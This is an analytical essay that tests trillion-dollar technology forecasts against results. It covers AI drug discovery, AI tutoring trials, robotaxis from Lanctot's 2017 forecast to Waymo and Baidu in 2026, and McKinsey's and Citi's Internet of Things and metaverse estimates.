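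PitchBook has some evidence for better odds. Its analysts found that drug companies built around AI had succeeded in about 80 to 90 percent of their Phase I trials, as reported in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But Phase I mainly tests safety, and many drugs fail later because they don't work. If about half of ordinary candidates pass Phase I, and AI raised that to 85 percent without changing the later stages, the overall success rate would rise from 7.9 to about 13 percent. To reach 17 percent, AI would also have to choose drugs that work better. Axios noted in July 2026 that the FDA had not yet approved a drug discovered by AI. Few drugs entering trials now could be on sale by 2030, so approvals won't confirm PitchBook's success rate by then, even if it is right.

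MarketPublishers' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmaceuticals*, a listing for a paid market report, covers a wider field but forecasts a much smaller market. It estimates the market for all AI in pharmaceuticals at $3.8 billion in 2025 and $15.2 billion in 2030. The listing explains little about its method and is no more reliable than PitchBook's table. The gap between the two forecasts grows from about $2 billion to $45 billion.

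Much of the value may never appear as sales of tools. Venture capitalists put $3.2 billion into AI-driven drug development in 12 months, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI may be the key to reigniting VC interest in biotech*. That is twice PitchBook's figure for the entire 2025 market for the tools. Many of the companies they fund are trying to sell medicines. A company with a better model of how molecules behave could license it to others, or use it to find a drug and sell that under patent. The second route takes longer and usually fails, but a patent keeps competitors out in a way that a software licence doesn't. If the builders of molecular world models take that route, their revenue will count as drug sales.

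### What a school or university can spend

School budgets leave little room for new software. A school with 500 pupils and $5 million a year might spend $4 million on staff and another $850,000 on buildings, transport, meals and energy. The remaining $150,000, or $300 a pupil, has to cover books, computers, software and teacher training. A product that cost $50 a pupil would take a sixth of that, and the head teacher would have to give up something else. Simulation wouldn't cut the wage bill much, since a class of 12-year-olds still needs an adult in the room.

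Universities have more flexibility because a central office can buy one licence for everybody. They can also test a product first. The University of Maryland developed an AI study assistant and was planning to give it to all 40,000 students, but the provost first asked an education researcher, Jing Liu, to study it. Liu found that it appeared to lower grades (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). A company that forecasts sales to universities should expect some buyers to run similar trials.

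### What trials of AI tutors have found

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 measured whether students used AI chat tutors that somebody else had bought for them, and whether the students' results improved. The tutors were not world models, so the trials can't show whether walking through a simulated cell teaches biology.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports results from Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning platform Khan Academy, in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the Maryland trial. All three give results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. The gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 60th from the bottom.

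| Trial | Students | Length | Effect (standard deviations) | How students used the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 aged 13 or older, 48 classes | 8 weeks | +0.26 | 69% reached the 12 hours requested |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils behind in maths, 18 middle schools | 2 school years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | Typical pupil messaged it on a third of practice days |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates, 30 instructors | 1 semester | −0.37 in sections of the same course | 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions |

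In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini in half of their maths lessons. They introduced the topic, had students work on it in pairs with the AI, and then led a discussion. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The result is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test, about 7 percent fewer than enrolled. Students who were already good at maths gained more. Schools in poor countries with too few qualified teachers may benefit most from such tools, but they have the least money to spend on them.

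The gain may come as much from the organised lessons as from the AI. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied Khan Academy in India. Supervision raised students' practice from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and their maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. They conclude that the main constraint on students is organisation, not technology or content.

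The Tennessee results fit that explanation. Pupils used Khanmigo during remedial lessons they already had to attend, and they gained about as much as would be expected, based on other studies, from Khan Academy without AI. Only 14.5 percent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders later described the tutor as "a non-event" for most students, and the organisation redesigned it to start automatically. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of two districts where use was lower still. Pupils spent about two minutes a week on an AI tutoring program in one district and five in the other, when their schools expected two half-hour sessions. Oreopoulos and Low argue that projections for AI tutoring should start from how students actually use it, and forecasters should do the same for simulated classrooms.

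At Maryland, the tutor seems to have replaced some of the students' own work. Their recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The fall in grades is less certain. Across all courses it was 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The abstract of the published version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, already an old model when the trial took place in autumn 2025.

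Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students whose instructors designed their own AI tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate courses. Current models can teach well, and the poor results come mostly from students who ignored the tutor or let it do the work.

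World models might help with the first of these problems. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths website that 6,000 Arizona pupils used in 2025–26, where they could talk with a cartoon version of their own teacher. About half of them solved at least two problems a week, far more than the 5 percent or so of pupils who usually use educational software as intended. Liu thinks the talking avatar was part of the attraction. If so, a world that pupils can walk around in might hold their attention even better. Still, only 6 percent of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week. Frequent users had higher scores, but the study wasn't randomized, so the difference may simply reflect their motivation.

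### The price of a simulated lesson

The Tennessee program cost about $15 per student per year. At that price, selling to all roughly 50 million US public school pupils would bring in $750 million a year. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a year and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, so a simulator that matched it would be worth far more than $15 to a struggling pupil. The seller could charge for that benefit only if the school had the money and no rival offered something similar for less.

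Computing costs would be a bigger obstacle than they are for chat tutors. A pupil who spent half an hour a week in a generated world would use 18 hours over a 36-week school year. At the hardware cost worked out for games, $3.04 an hour, those hours would cost about $55, more than three times the per-pupil price of the entire Tennessee program. At the price Google charges developers for Genie 4, they would cost about $6,500, as much as many schools would pay for a human tutor. Both figures will fall, though chips are harder to share when an entire class logs on at nine in the morning.

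As with games, a publisher could avoid most of the cost by generating a cell or a Roman street once and selling it as an ordinary program. The world-model company's market would then depend on how much publishers spend to make lessons.

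## Self-driving cars: an earlier trillion-dollar forecast

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for today's forecasts about robots and world models. A driverless taxi is physical AI, analysts made a trillion-dollar forecast for the business in 2017, with a target date, and nearly ten years of results are now available to compare with it.

*Accelerating the Future* (Lanctot, 2017) predicted a "passenger economy" worth $7 trillion a year by 2050. The research firm Strategy Analytics produced the study, and Intel paid for it. According to the study, Intel hired the firm "to validate the hypothesis" that such an economy was coming. Intel was then buying Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, for about $15 billion, so it had an interest in a large forecast.

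### What the $7 trillion counted

| Part of the forecast | Revenue in 2050 | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer services | $3.7 trillion | Driverless taxis, shared cars |
| Business services | $3.0 trillion | Long-haul trucking ($2.6 trillion), deliveries |
| New services | $0.2 trillion | Mobile shops, clinics and hotel rooms |

Lanctot built the taxi estimate from the bottom up, multiplying the number of vehicles by fares per day and the average fare. The $3.7 trillion for consumer services comes to about $380 a year for each person alive in 2050, which is high but not absurd. He had no consistent worldwide data on trucking, so he assumed that the United States makes up 35 percent of the global market and gave driverless trucks about half of the total. More than a third of the $7 trillion therefore depends on a top-down guess about trucking.

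The $7 trillion is all vendor revenue from services. Lanctot left out sales of vehicles and of the technology inside them, so the total does not include Intel's own products. It also excludes the time passengers would save, although the study's definition of the passenger economy includes that time. Lanctot estimated the time saved in hours, and his estimate is too high. He calculated that 300 million commuters who drive for half an hour a day would gain over 60 billion hours a year, but they would gain only about 55 billion even if they commuted every day.

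Much of the revenue would replace money that people already spend on cars. The study puts the cost of owning a car in Germany at $8,800 a year. If a household sold its car and spent $7,000 a year on driverless taxis, the passenger economy would grow by $7,000, but the household would be only $1,800 better off. The study also compares the $7 trillion with the combined GDP of Japan and Brazil, although the $7 trillion measures sales and GDP measures value added.

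Lanctot assumed that "Level 5" vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could, would spread widely from 2035 and make up nearly half of all vehicles sold in 2050. He expected total revenue of up to $800 billion from 2030 to 2035. Intel's press release gave the figure as $800 billion in 2035 alone, a much bolder forecast.

### The companies' own deadlines

The companies building the cars were far more optimistic about dates. After General Motors invested $500 million in the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2016, the two planned to put a driverless fleet on the road as early as 2018. Lanctot reports that Lyft expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by 2020. Ford promised in 2016 to be mass-producing a driverless car for ride services by 2021.

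All three dates passed without the promised cars. Cruise, GM's self-driving company, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, but GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their driving software, in 2022. Lanctot, the outside analyst, did much better on timing than the companies. He had warned that the technology was years away and that the necessary changes in regulation would take generations.

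### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, clearly leads in the United States. According to Oh in Sherwood News, it has grown from 50,000 paid rides a week in 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives the later figures.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
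| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Waymo's service now covers 15 US cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Recall filings from November list 4,488 vehicles. Public ride figures have hardly changed since March, but FutureSearch thinks Waymo actually provides between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week, because its cars drove about 50 percent more miles a week in November than in the second quarter.

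Alphabet, which owns Waymo, doesn't publish Waymo's revenue. It reports Waymo within a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Other Bets also sells internet services, so at that pace Waymo's revenue is below $1.5 billion a year. In February, Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, put Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion that month, about 355 times Sacra's estimate, in a funding round that raised $16 billion. Waymo borrowed another $5 billion in October.

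The leading Chinese service is Baidu's Apollo Go, which competes with Pony.ai and WeRide. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that it had reached 30 cities by October and that its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. The 30 cities include some where Baidu is still testing, such as London and Hong Kong. Driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170 percent in a quarter. However, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) notes that Baidu did not disclose fleet size, rides per car or revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether each car gave more rides or Baidu added more cars.

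Investors are still funding the technology. Wright and colleagues found that investors put $23.5 billion into autonomy and perception software, the programs that let a vehicle see and steer, between 2022 and 2025. Among the markets they covered, only foundation models attracted more. They estimate that the total addressable market for this software will grow 6 percent a year, from $31 billion in 2025 to $42 billion in 2030. The 2025 figure is far more than robotaxis earned, so it probably includes driver assistance in ordinary cars. The estimate also covers the kind of technology that Lanctot excluded, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his forecast.

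### Rare events

Driving software could handle ordinary traffic years before anyone could safely remove the driver, because a car also has to handle rare situations. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company never recovered.

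By 2026, Waymo's cars had driven well over 170 million miles without a driver, but they still handled some rare events badly. In early May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some had driven onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reported. Later that month, it stopped all its freeway rides. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed construction zones.

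Waymo recalled the cars again and returned to the freeways in late July. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco, and that the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. Roadworks are a familiar hazard, and Waymo had known for months that its cars handled them badly, so the second failure reflects worse on its testing than the first.

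Safety is slow to prove because serious crashes are rare. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. By a standard statistical rule, a company needs about three times that distance, 240 million miles, without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A start-up with 50 test cars that each drive 300 miles a day would need 44 years, while Waymo's fleet, which FutureSearch puts at about 6 million miles a week, would need 40 weeks. Major changes to the software may also weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

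Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents suggest. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 201 collisions of any kind in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. Regulators still stopped the freeway service, because a car that enters a closed lane endangers road workers even if the average collision rate is low.

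### How world models help

A world model lets engineers create rare events instead of waiting for them. In Calcalist's *Inside Nvidia’s quest to build AI that understands physics*, Nvidia's Lebaredian gave the example of a child running into a snowy road. Engineers could start with a recording of the road on a sunny day and have the model add the snow and the child. The model generates what each of the car's sensors would pick up, and these views have to agree. The driving software then responds, and the model computes the next moment from that response.

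This last step is the main advantage over replaying a recording. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did, recorded video keeps moving at the original speed, but a world model can show the child passing safely in front. Engineers can then vary the speed, the light and the depth of the snow, and count the collisions. On real roads, a fleet the size of Waymo's would meet a once-in-10-million-miles event only about every 12 days, and its engineers couldn't control the conditions.

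As with training data for robots, the simulated physics has to be right. Engineers also have to think of the event, or the model has to generate it without being asked, and few people would have thought of a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked over.

Driving companies are adopting world models anyway. Baidu introduced one called Apollo World on 3 November 2026 (Lucia, *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, 2026) and told Reuters that the model is already training its robotaxi fleet (*China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026). Autonomy software is Wright and colleagues' favourite investment in transport, partly because synthetic data provides far more crashes and obstacles than real driving does, which they expect to speed up training.

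It is still unclear whether world models have shortened testing. Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities in October, much faster than in earlier years, but it also had more cars, money and experience. To isolate the effect, an operator would have to publish the number of real test miles, or the months between first mapping and first paid ride, for similar cities before and after it adopted a world model. Faster training also doesn't guarantee faster approval, since regulators have to trust the simulation.

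### What each new city costs

Expanding to a new city costs robotaxi companies money, while software companies can usually do it at almost no extra cost. Before its planned launch in Germany, Waymo has to map the streets and test the cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In some cities it gets from mapping to paid rides in a few months, but Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* notes that progress is much slower where there are no rules for robotaxis. Even in California, where Waymo has operated for years, a late permit slowed its expansion and kept rides in its newest vehicle free, Ars Technica reported in July 2026.

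Suppose, to use invented amounts, that opening a city costs $30 million for mapping, testing, depots and permits, and that each car then earns $50 a day more than it costs to run. The company would need about 16 years to recover the money with 100 cars, but less than two with 1,000. These fleet sizes are realistic. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates from September, which give Waymo more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, about 100 in Dallas, and only dozens in Denver and San Antonio.

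Adding cars helps only while there are enough riders. In the third quarter, Waymo's California cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, 4.25 of them with the passenger on board. The share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was sending cars to prepare new areas. Remote staff also helped the cars about four times per 100 rides, so the company still pays for human labour.

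Baidu's service in Wuhan shows how little success in one city guarantees elsewhere. Baidu said in August 2025 that its self-driving cars there broke even, meaning each car's fares covered its direct operating costs but not the company's other expenses. Huxiu attributes this to dense demand, the right number of cars, favourable rules and a vehicle that cost only 204,600 yuan (about $28,000). In late March 2026 many of the cars stopped in traffic, and Baidu suspended its paid service across the city. In November it was running road tests in one district to prepare for a gradual return.

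### Wrong or only late

Lanctot's first checkpoint is 2030 to 2035, so nobody can call the forecast wrong yet. If all driverless taxi, delivery and freight services earn $3 billion worldwide in 2026, which is probably an overestimate, their revenue would have to grow by about 69 percent a year to total $800 billion between 2030 and 2035. It would reach about $340 billion in 2035. To earn $800 billion in 2035 alone, as in Intel's press release, they would have to grow by 86 percent a year.

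Waymo has grown faster than that. After fifteen years of development, its rides increased tenfold in less than two years, and they more than tripled in 2025. Companies that get past the safety problem can evidently expand quickly. But by Hubbard's figures, Waymo's California rides in September were only 50 percent higher than a year earlier. Waymo (2025) said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, while FutureSearch expects it to report about 650,000 a week early next year. If growth stays near 50 percent a year, the worldwide total in 2035 would be about $115 billion, a third of what the forecast requires.

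A delay would hurt investors even if the $7 trillion eventually arrived. Ford and GM invested in driverless taxis, which turned out to work, but Ford gave up on Argo AI in 2022, before Waymo's rides began to multiply, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, before most of that growth. Lanctot's forecast also assumed more capable vehicles than today's. It assumed that nearly half of all new vehicles would be Level 5, but none of Waymo's cars are, because they operate only in areas that the company has prepared.

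The trucking part of the forecast is the least tested. Robotaxi fares are little evidence of whether haulage companies will hand over half of long-distance freight, which the forecast values at $2.6 trillion, to driverless trucks. Wright and colleagues point out a possible advantage that taxis lack, which is that the legal limits on truckers' hours may not apply to driverless trucks. A truck that can run through the night could earn more than one that has to stop while its driver sleeps, but it would need to use the freeways that California has just closed to Waymo's cars.

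## The Internet of Things and the metaverse: two forecasts checked against results

The first revenue figure in Lanctot's forecast for self-driving cars is for 2035, so it can't be checked until then. McKinsey made a forecast with an earlier deadline in 2015, when it estimated that the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday objects and machines that report data over a network, would be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. In 2022 it estimated that the metaverse, shared virtual worlds in which people would meet, play and shop, would be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030. Both forecasts are relevant to world models because physical AI would work in the same factories and vehicles as the IoT's sensors, and systems such as Genie generate the kind of world that the metaverse was going to need.

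### Nine settings and three inputs

In *The Internet of Things* (2021), Chui, Collins and Patel reviewed the 2015 estimate for McKinsey, using the same method. They include sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch something) that exchange data with computers over a network, but not smartphones and personal computers, which mainly take deliberate input from people.

McKinsey's analysts divided the world into nine settings, including factories, homes, cities and vehicles, and listed the uses for connected devices in each. For every use, they estimated the money at stake, the fraction of potential users who would adopt the technology, and the improvement it would bring them:

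yearly value = baseline × adoption × impact

Suppose the world's factories spend $1 trillion a year on maintenance. If 40 percent of them install sensors that detect failing machines early, and the sensors cut their maintenance costs by 25 percent, they save $100 billion a year. If only 20 percent install them and the sensors cut costs by 15 percent, they save $30 billion. Moderate doubt about two inputs produces a threefold range, about as wide as the published one.

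This method is bottom-up, so a sceptic can check each input. It measures economic value. Chui and colleagues state that their figures represent neither GDP nor sales of IoT products, and that they include consumer surplus, the benefit customers get beyond the price they pay. They did not adjust the figures for risk or probability.

They also caution that the estimates are "not additive" because some uses overlap. Yet their headline figure for 2030, $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion, equals the sum of the estimates for the nine settings to within rounding, so it probably counts some benefits twice.

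### What the 2021 review found

Chui and colleagues put the value captured from the Internet of Things in 2020 at $1.6 trillion, at the lower end of the $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion that McKinsey had expected. Their breakdown by setting shows that $1.6 trillion is the top of their estimated range.

| Setting | 2020, as expected in 2015 | 2020, as estimated in 2021 | 2025, as expected in 2015 | 2025, as revised in 2021 |
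|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | $350–1,075 billion | $140–360 billion | $1,200–3,700 billion | $690–1,750 billion |
| Cities | $120–730 billion | $160–290 billion | $930–1,700 billion | $470–840 billion |
| Vehicles | $130–460 billion | $70–120 billion | $210–740 billion | $210–340 billion |
| Home | $60–100 billion | $90–160 billion | $200–350 billion | $280–520 billion |
| All nine settings | $1,100–3,600 billion | $740–1,600 billion | $3,900–11,100 billion | $2,800–6,300 billion |

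The middle of the 2020 range is about $1.2 trillion, barely above the lowest outcome McKinsey had expected. Elsewhere in the same review, Chui and colleagues use $1.3 trillion. Experts judged adoption and impact for 2020 just as they did for 2030, so these figures are partly opinion, unlike a company's sales figures.

Slower adoption accounts for 75 percent of the cut to the top figure for 2025, and smaller benefits per user account for the other 25 percent. Outside conditions such as GDP growth and oil prices made little difference. Chui and colleagues found that the technology was generally good enough and that customers saw value in it. But 70 percent of manufacturers had not moved beyond trial projects, which the review calls "pilot purgatory".

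A factory might use sensors on one production line to predict correctly that a pump will fail, then get stuck when it tries to extend the system to 40 lines. Extending it means connecting machines from a dozen makers, protecting them all from hackers, and persuading the maintenance crew to abandon a schedule it has followed for years. Chui and colleagues say too many organisations treat the IoT as a technology project when it requires a change in how they operate. Incompatible equipment affects the largest forecasts most. Up to 74 percent of the top estimate for 2030, or about $9.3 trillion, depends on systems from different makers working together.

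Homes were the only setting to beat the 2015 estimates for both 2020 and 2025. In rich countries, the share of households with robot vacuum cleaners and similar devices rose from 3 to 10 percent. A family can use a robot vacuum without connecting it to other machines or retraining staff, which probably explains much of the difference between homes and other settings. In vehicles, the review attributes the shortfall partly to self-driving, which had proved harder than McKinsey's analysts expected.

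### Devices and sales

The other famous IoT forecast came from Cisco, which sells networking equipment. In 2011 it forecast 50 billion connected devices by 2020, counting phones and computers and assuming that the total would keep doubling every five years. Research firms counted a little over 20 billion devices in 2020, or roughly 12 billion without phones and computers. By 2025 the count without phones and computers was about 20 billion. Vaguer forecasts did better. A 2015 column, *Measuring the Economic Potential of the Internet of Things*, correctly expected "tens of billions" of devices by 2025, but that range was wide enough to include 90 billion.

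Device counts also allow a crude check of McKinsey's estimate. If value had grown in proportion to the number of devices, it would have risen from $1.6 trillion in 2020 to about $2.7 trillion in 2025, well below the original minimum of $3.9 trillion. The true figure could be higher, since each device may have become more useful.

Sellers' revenue was much smaller. Estimates of customer spending on the IoT in 2025 run from roughly $300 billion to a little under $1 trillion, depending on how much ordinary IT work they include. An investor who took $11.1 trillion as the sellers' market would have overestimated it by a factor of at least eleven. Sellers received between 5 and 35 percent of the value in the revised range for 2025. The industry is still large, and a company that based its business plan on the number of robot vacuums or connected machines could have done well.

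### The $5 trillion metaverse

McKinsey (2022) made a "preliminary forecast" that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value by 2030. E-commerce was the largest part, at $2.6 trillion. Virtual learning came to $270 billion, advertising to $206 billion and gaming to $125 billion.

People already spent more than $5 trillion shopping online in 2022. The metaverse forecast's e-commerce figure is so large that it must consist mainly of the price of goods, most of which shoppers would have bought anyway. Suppose a customer inspects an $800 wardrobe in a virtual showroom and orders it. The company that runs the showroom might get $8, while the furniture maker, the delivery company and the shop share the rest. Counting the full price towards the metaverse gives a figure a hundred times the showroom company's sales. If the customer would otherwise have bought the wardrobe from the shop's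 ordinary website, the showroom has added no spending.

McKinsey's estimate of metaverse investment also seems to include conventional business. *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022), a set of McKinsey slides for the International Monetary Fund, put investment that year at about $120 billion, including $90 billion to $100 billion of acquisitions. The acquisitions probably include Microsoft's $69 billion agreement in January 2022 to buy the games publisher Activision Blizzard, because no other deal that year could account for most of such a total. Activision's income came from conventional games such as *Call of Duty*. McKinsey also reported that a quarter of the executives it surveyed expected the metaverse to supply more than 15 percent of their companies' revenue within five years, or by 2027.

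### Citi's grid

Citi's estimate, $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, is top-down. According to Citi's *Life, the Metaverse and Everything* (2022), its analysts took a forecast of world GDP in 2030, $127.9 trillion, and multiplied it by two percentages:

metaverse = world GDP × digital share of GDP × metaverse share of digital

| Metaverse share of digital | Digital is 15% of GDP | 20% | 25% | 30% |
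|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| 20% | $3.8 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $6.4 trillion | $7.7 trillion |
| 30% | $5.8 trillion | $7.7 trillion | $9.6 trillion | $11.5 trillion |
| 40% | $7.7 trillion | $10.2 trillion | $12.8 trillion | $15.3 trillion |
| 50% | $9.6 trillion | $12.8 trillion | $16.0 trillion | $19.2 trillion |

Citi gives some support for the digital share by citing an estimate of 24.3 percent for 2025, but it offers only "various scenarios" for the metaverse share. The headline range roughly matches a metaverse share of 30 to 40 percent. At 10 percent, the largest result is $3.8 trillion. The whole grid can be calculated without any knowledge of virtual worlds, and its results range tenfold, from $1.9 trillion to $19.2 trillion.

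Citi wrote that the metaverse's total addressable market should, in theory, be all internet-related revenue plus the revenue of the physical activities that the metaverse displaces. It also expected about five billion users, because people could enter by phone, console or computer. Dividing the forecast by five billion gives $1,600 to $2,600 a year per user, while Newzoo estimates that the average paying gamer spends $119.70.

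Other analysts reached similar sums. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs called the metaverse an "$8 trillion market opportunity", according to Fortune (2022).

### Meta's results

Facebook's owner, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has bet more on the metaverse than any other company. Its Reality Labs division sells virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and the software for them. Meta (2026) reported that the division lost $17.7 billion on revenue of $2.15 billion in 2024, and $19.2 billion on revenue of $2.21 billion in 2025. Meta therefore spent $9.70 for every dollar of Reality Labs revenue in 2025, when the division brought in about 1 percent of the company's total revenue.

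Meta doesn't publish its headset sales, but industry trackers reported that worldwide shipments fell every year from 2022 to 2024. Revenue gives a rough limit on Meta's sales. If all of Reality Labs' $2.21 billion in 2025 revenue had come from headsets at an average of $300, the price of the basic Quest 3S, Meta would have sold about 7 million, or one for every 700 users Citi expected. In the last quarter of 2025, usually the strongest because of Christmas, Reality Labs revenue fell 12 percent from a year earlier. Meta (2025) had warned of a decline, partly because the Quest 3S had gone on sale in the same quarter of 2024 and retailers had stocked up early.

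Meta has shifted its spending toward AI without closing Reality Labs. Its capital spending, which goes largely on computing for AI, was $72.2 billion in 2025. By October 2026 the company expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion that year, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million, according to the same article. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, now describes the company's goal as "personal superintelligence", as Meta (2026) reported in October.

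Meta's losses reflect its spending, not the size of the market, and Reality Labs is only part of the metaverse. Citi's broad definition also includes Roblox and other online worlds that people visit on a phone, and some are growing. But the forecast is far off even on generous assumptions. If everything else in the metaverse had earned fifty times as much as Reality Labs in 2025, the total would have been about $113 billion. It would have to more than double every year to reach $5 trillion in 2030. McKinsey's total could reach that figure sooner by counting ordinary online shopping with a few three-dimensional pictures, but that would be weak evidence of demand for virtual worlds.

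The two technologies fell short of their forecasts in different ways. Customers bought billions of connected devices and many of these customers benefited, but sellers earned far less than the headline forecast suggested. Few customers have shown that they want the metaverse as its promoters described it, even though most people already own a phone that could give them cheap access.

### Potential and prediction

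Forecasters can reply that they only described a potential. This defence has some force for the IoT, because McKinsey published both a low and a high figure, listed its inputs, and reviewed its forecast six years later to find out what had gone wrong. Few forecasters review their work this way, and the review's explanation of slow adoption is more useful than the original total.

The conditions were much weaker in the publicity. Manyika, Chui and colleagues (2015) introduced the findings of *Unlocking the potential of the Internet of Things* with the condition "If policy makers and businesses get it right". The only way to tell whether businesses got it right is to look at how much value appeared, so no result could prove the forecast wrong. A condition such as "if machines from different makers can exchange data" would have been testable. They gave only the top figure, $11.1 trillion, in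 the same introduction, and added in the summary that the hype might understate the potential.

Reporters then dropped the remaining caution. Hernandez, in *IoT potentially an $11 trillion market by 2025*, described an estimate of economic value as a market size and reported that smart cities would contribute up to $1.7 trillion. Axios' *Internet of Things projected to generate up to $12.6 trillion by 2030* (2021) also put only the top figure in the headline. That figure came from the review in which McKinsey cut the top of its 2025 estimate by 44 percent. McKinsey made this headline easy to write, because the new maximum was higher than the old one, though for a date five years later.

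McKinsey also presented the review under the titles *The accelerating value of the Internet of Things* and *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030* (2021). The first acknowledges that growth would be slower than the 2015 team had estimated. The titles are accurate in dollars, since the top estimate rises by $4.7 trillion between 2020 and 2025 and by $6.3 trillion in the next five years. However, the same estimates imply that annual percentage growth would fall from about 32 percent to 15 percent.

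The defence is weaker for the metaverse. McKinsey used the word "forecast" and told companies in June 2022 that the metaverse was too big to ignore. By January 2023 it acknowledged that the metaverse's future was "far from certain", but still advised chief executives to start small and plan for a larger commitment. In the slides for the IMF, under the subtitle "Separating 'hype' from reality", the metaverse "may reach" $5 trillion, without the qualifier "up to". PocketGamer.biz's *McKinsey & Company report predicts $5 trillion in metaverse earnings by 2030* had already presented the value as earnings.

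Citi was more candid, noting in its summary that some industry experts considered the metaverse more hype than substance. It also said the full vision would probably need computing to become more than 1,000 times as efficient. But readers need to know how likely that improvement is by 2030, and Citi's forecast of $8 trillion to $13 trillion makes no allowance for failure to achieve it. Ronit Ghose, one of the Citi executives behind the research, described the market as "$10 trillion plus", according to Ledger Insights' *Citi report values metaverse at $10 trillion plus by 2030*.

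Both firms stood to gain from large forecasts. McKinsey advises companies on adopting new technology, and by 2021 its IoT practice had served more than 350 large clients. A client who believes the market could reach trillions of dollars is more likely to pay for a strategy. Chui and colleagues state that no outside organisation commissioned their work, which makes it more independent than Lanctot's work for Intel, but one of the three authors was the senior partner who ran the IoT practice.

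### The same arguments for world models

Many of the uses in the metaverse forecasts also appear in the claims for world models. Decart's virtual clothes-fitting falls under e-commerce, which McKinsey put at $2.6 trillion, and Li's students walking through historical events fall under virtual learning, which it put at $270 billion. The learning figure presumably includes training at work, but it is still 360 times the revenue from selling to every US public school pupil at the price of the Tennessee tutoring program. Citi's claim on all internet revenue resembles Huang's remark about being exposed to the whole world economy.

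Supporters of world models can reasonably answer that Genie removes a real obstacle to supplying virtual worlds. Building one used to take large teams of artists, so most of the places that metaverse companies could afford to offer were sparse and dull. Genie makes a new world from a sentence, on an ordinary screen, without a headset. But this doesn't show that people want to shop or attend meetings in a generated world. The computing problem that Citi identified also remains, because Google's price for Genie 4 is still far above what an hour of ordinary play is worth.

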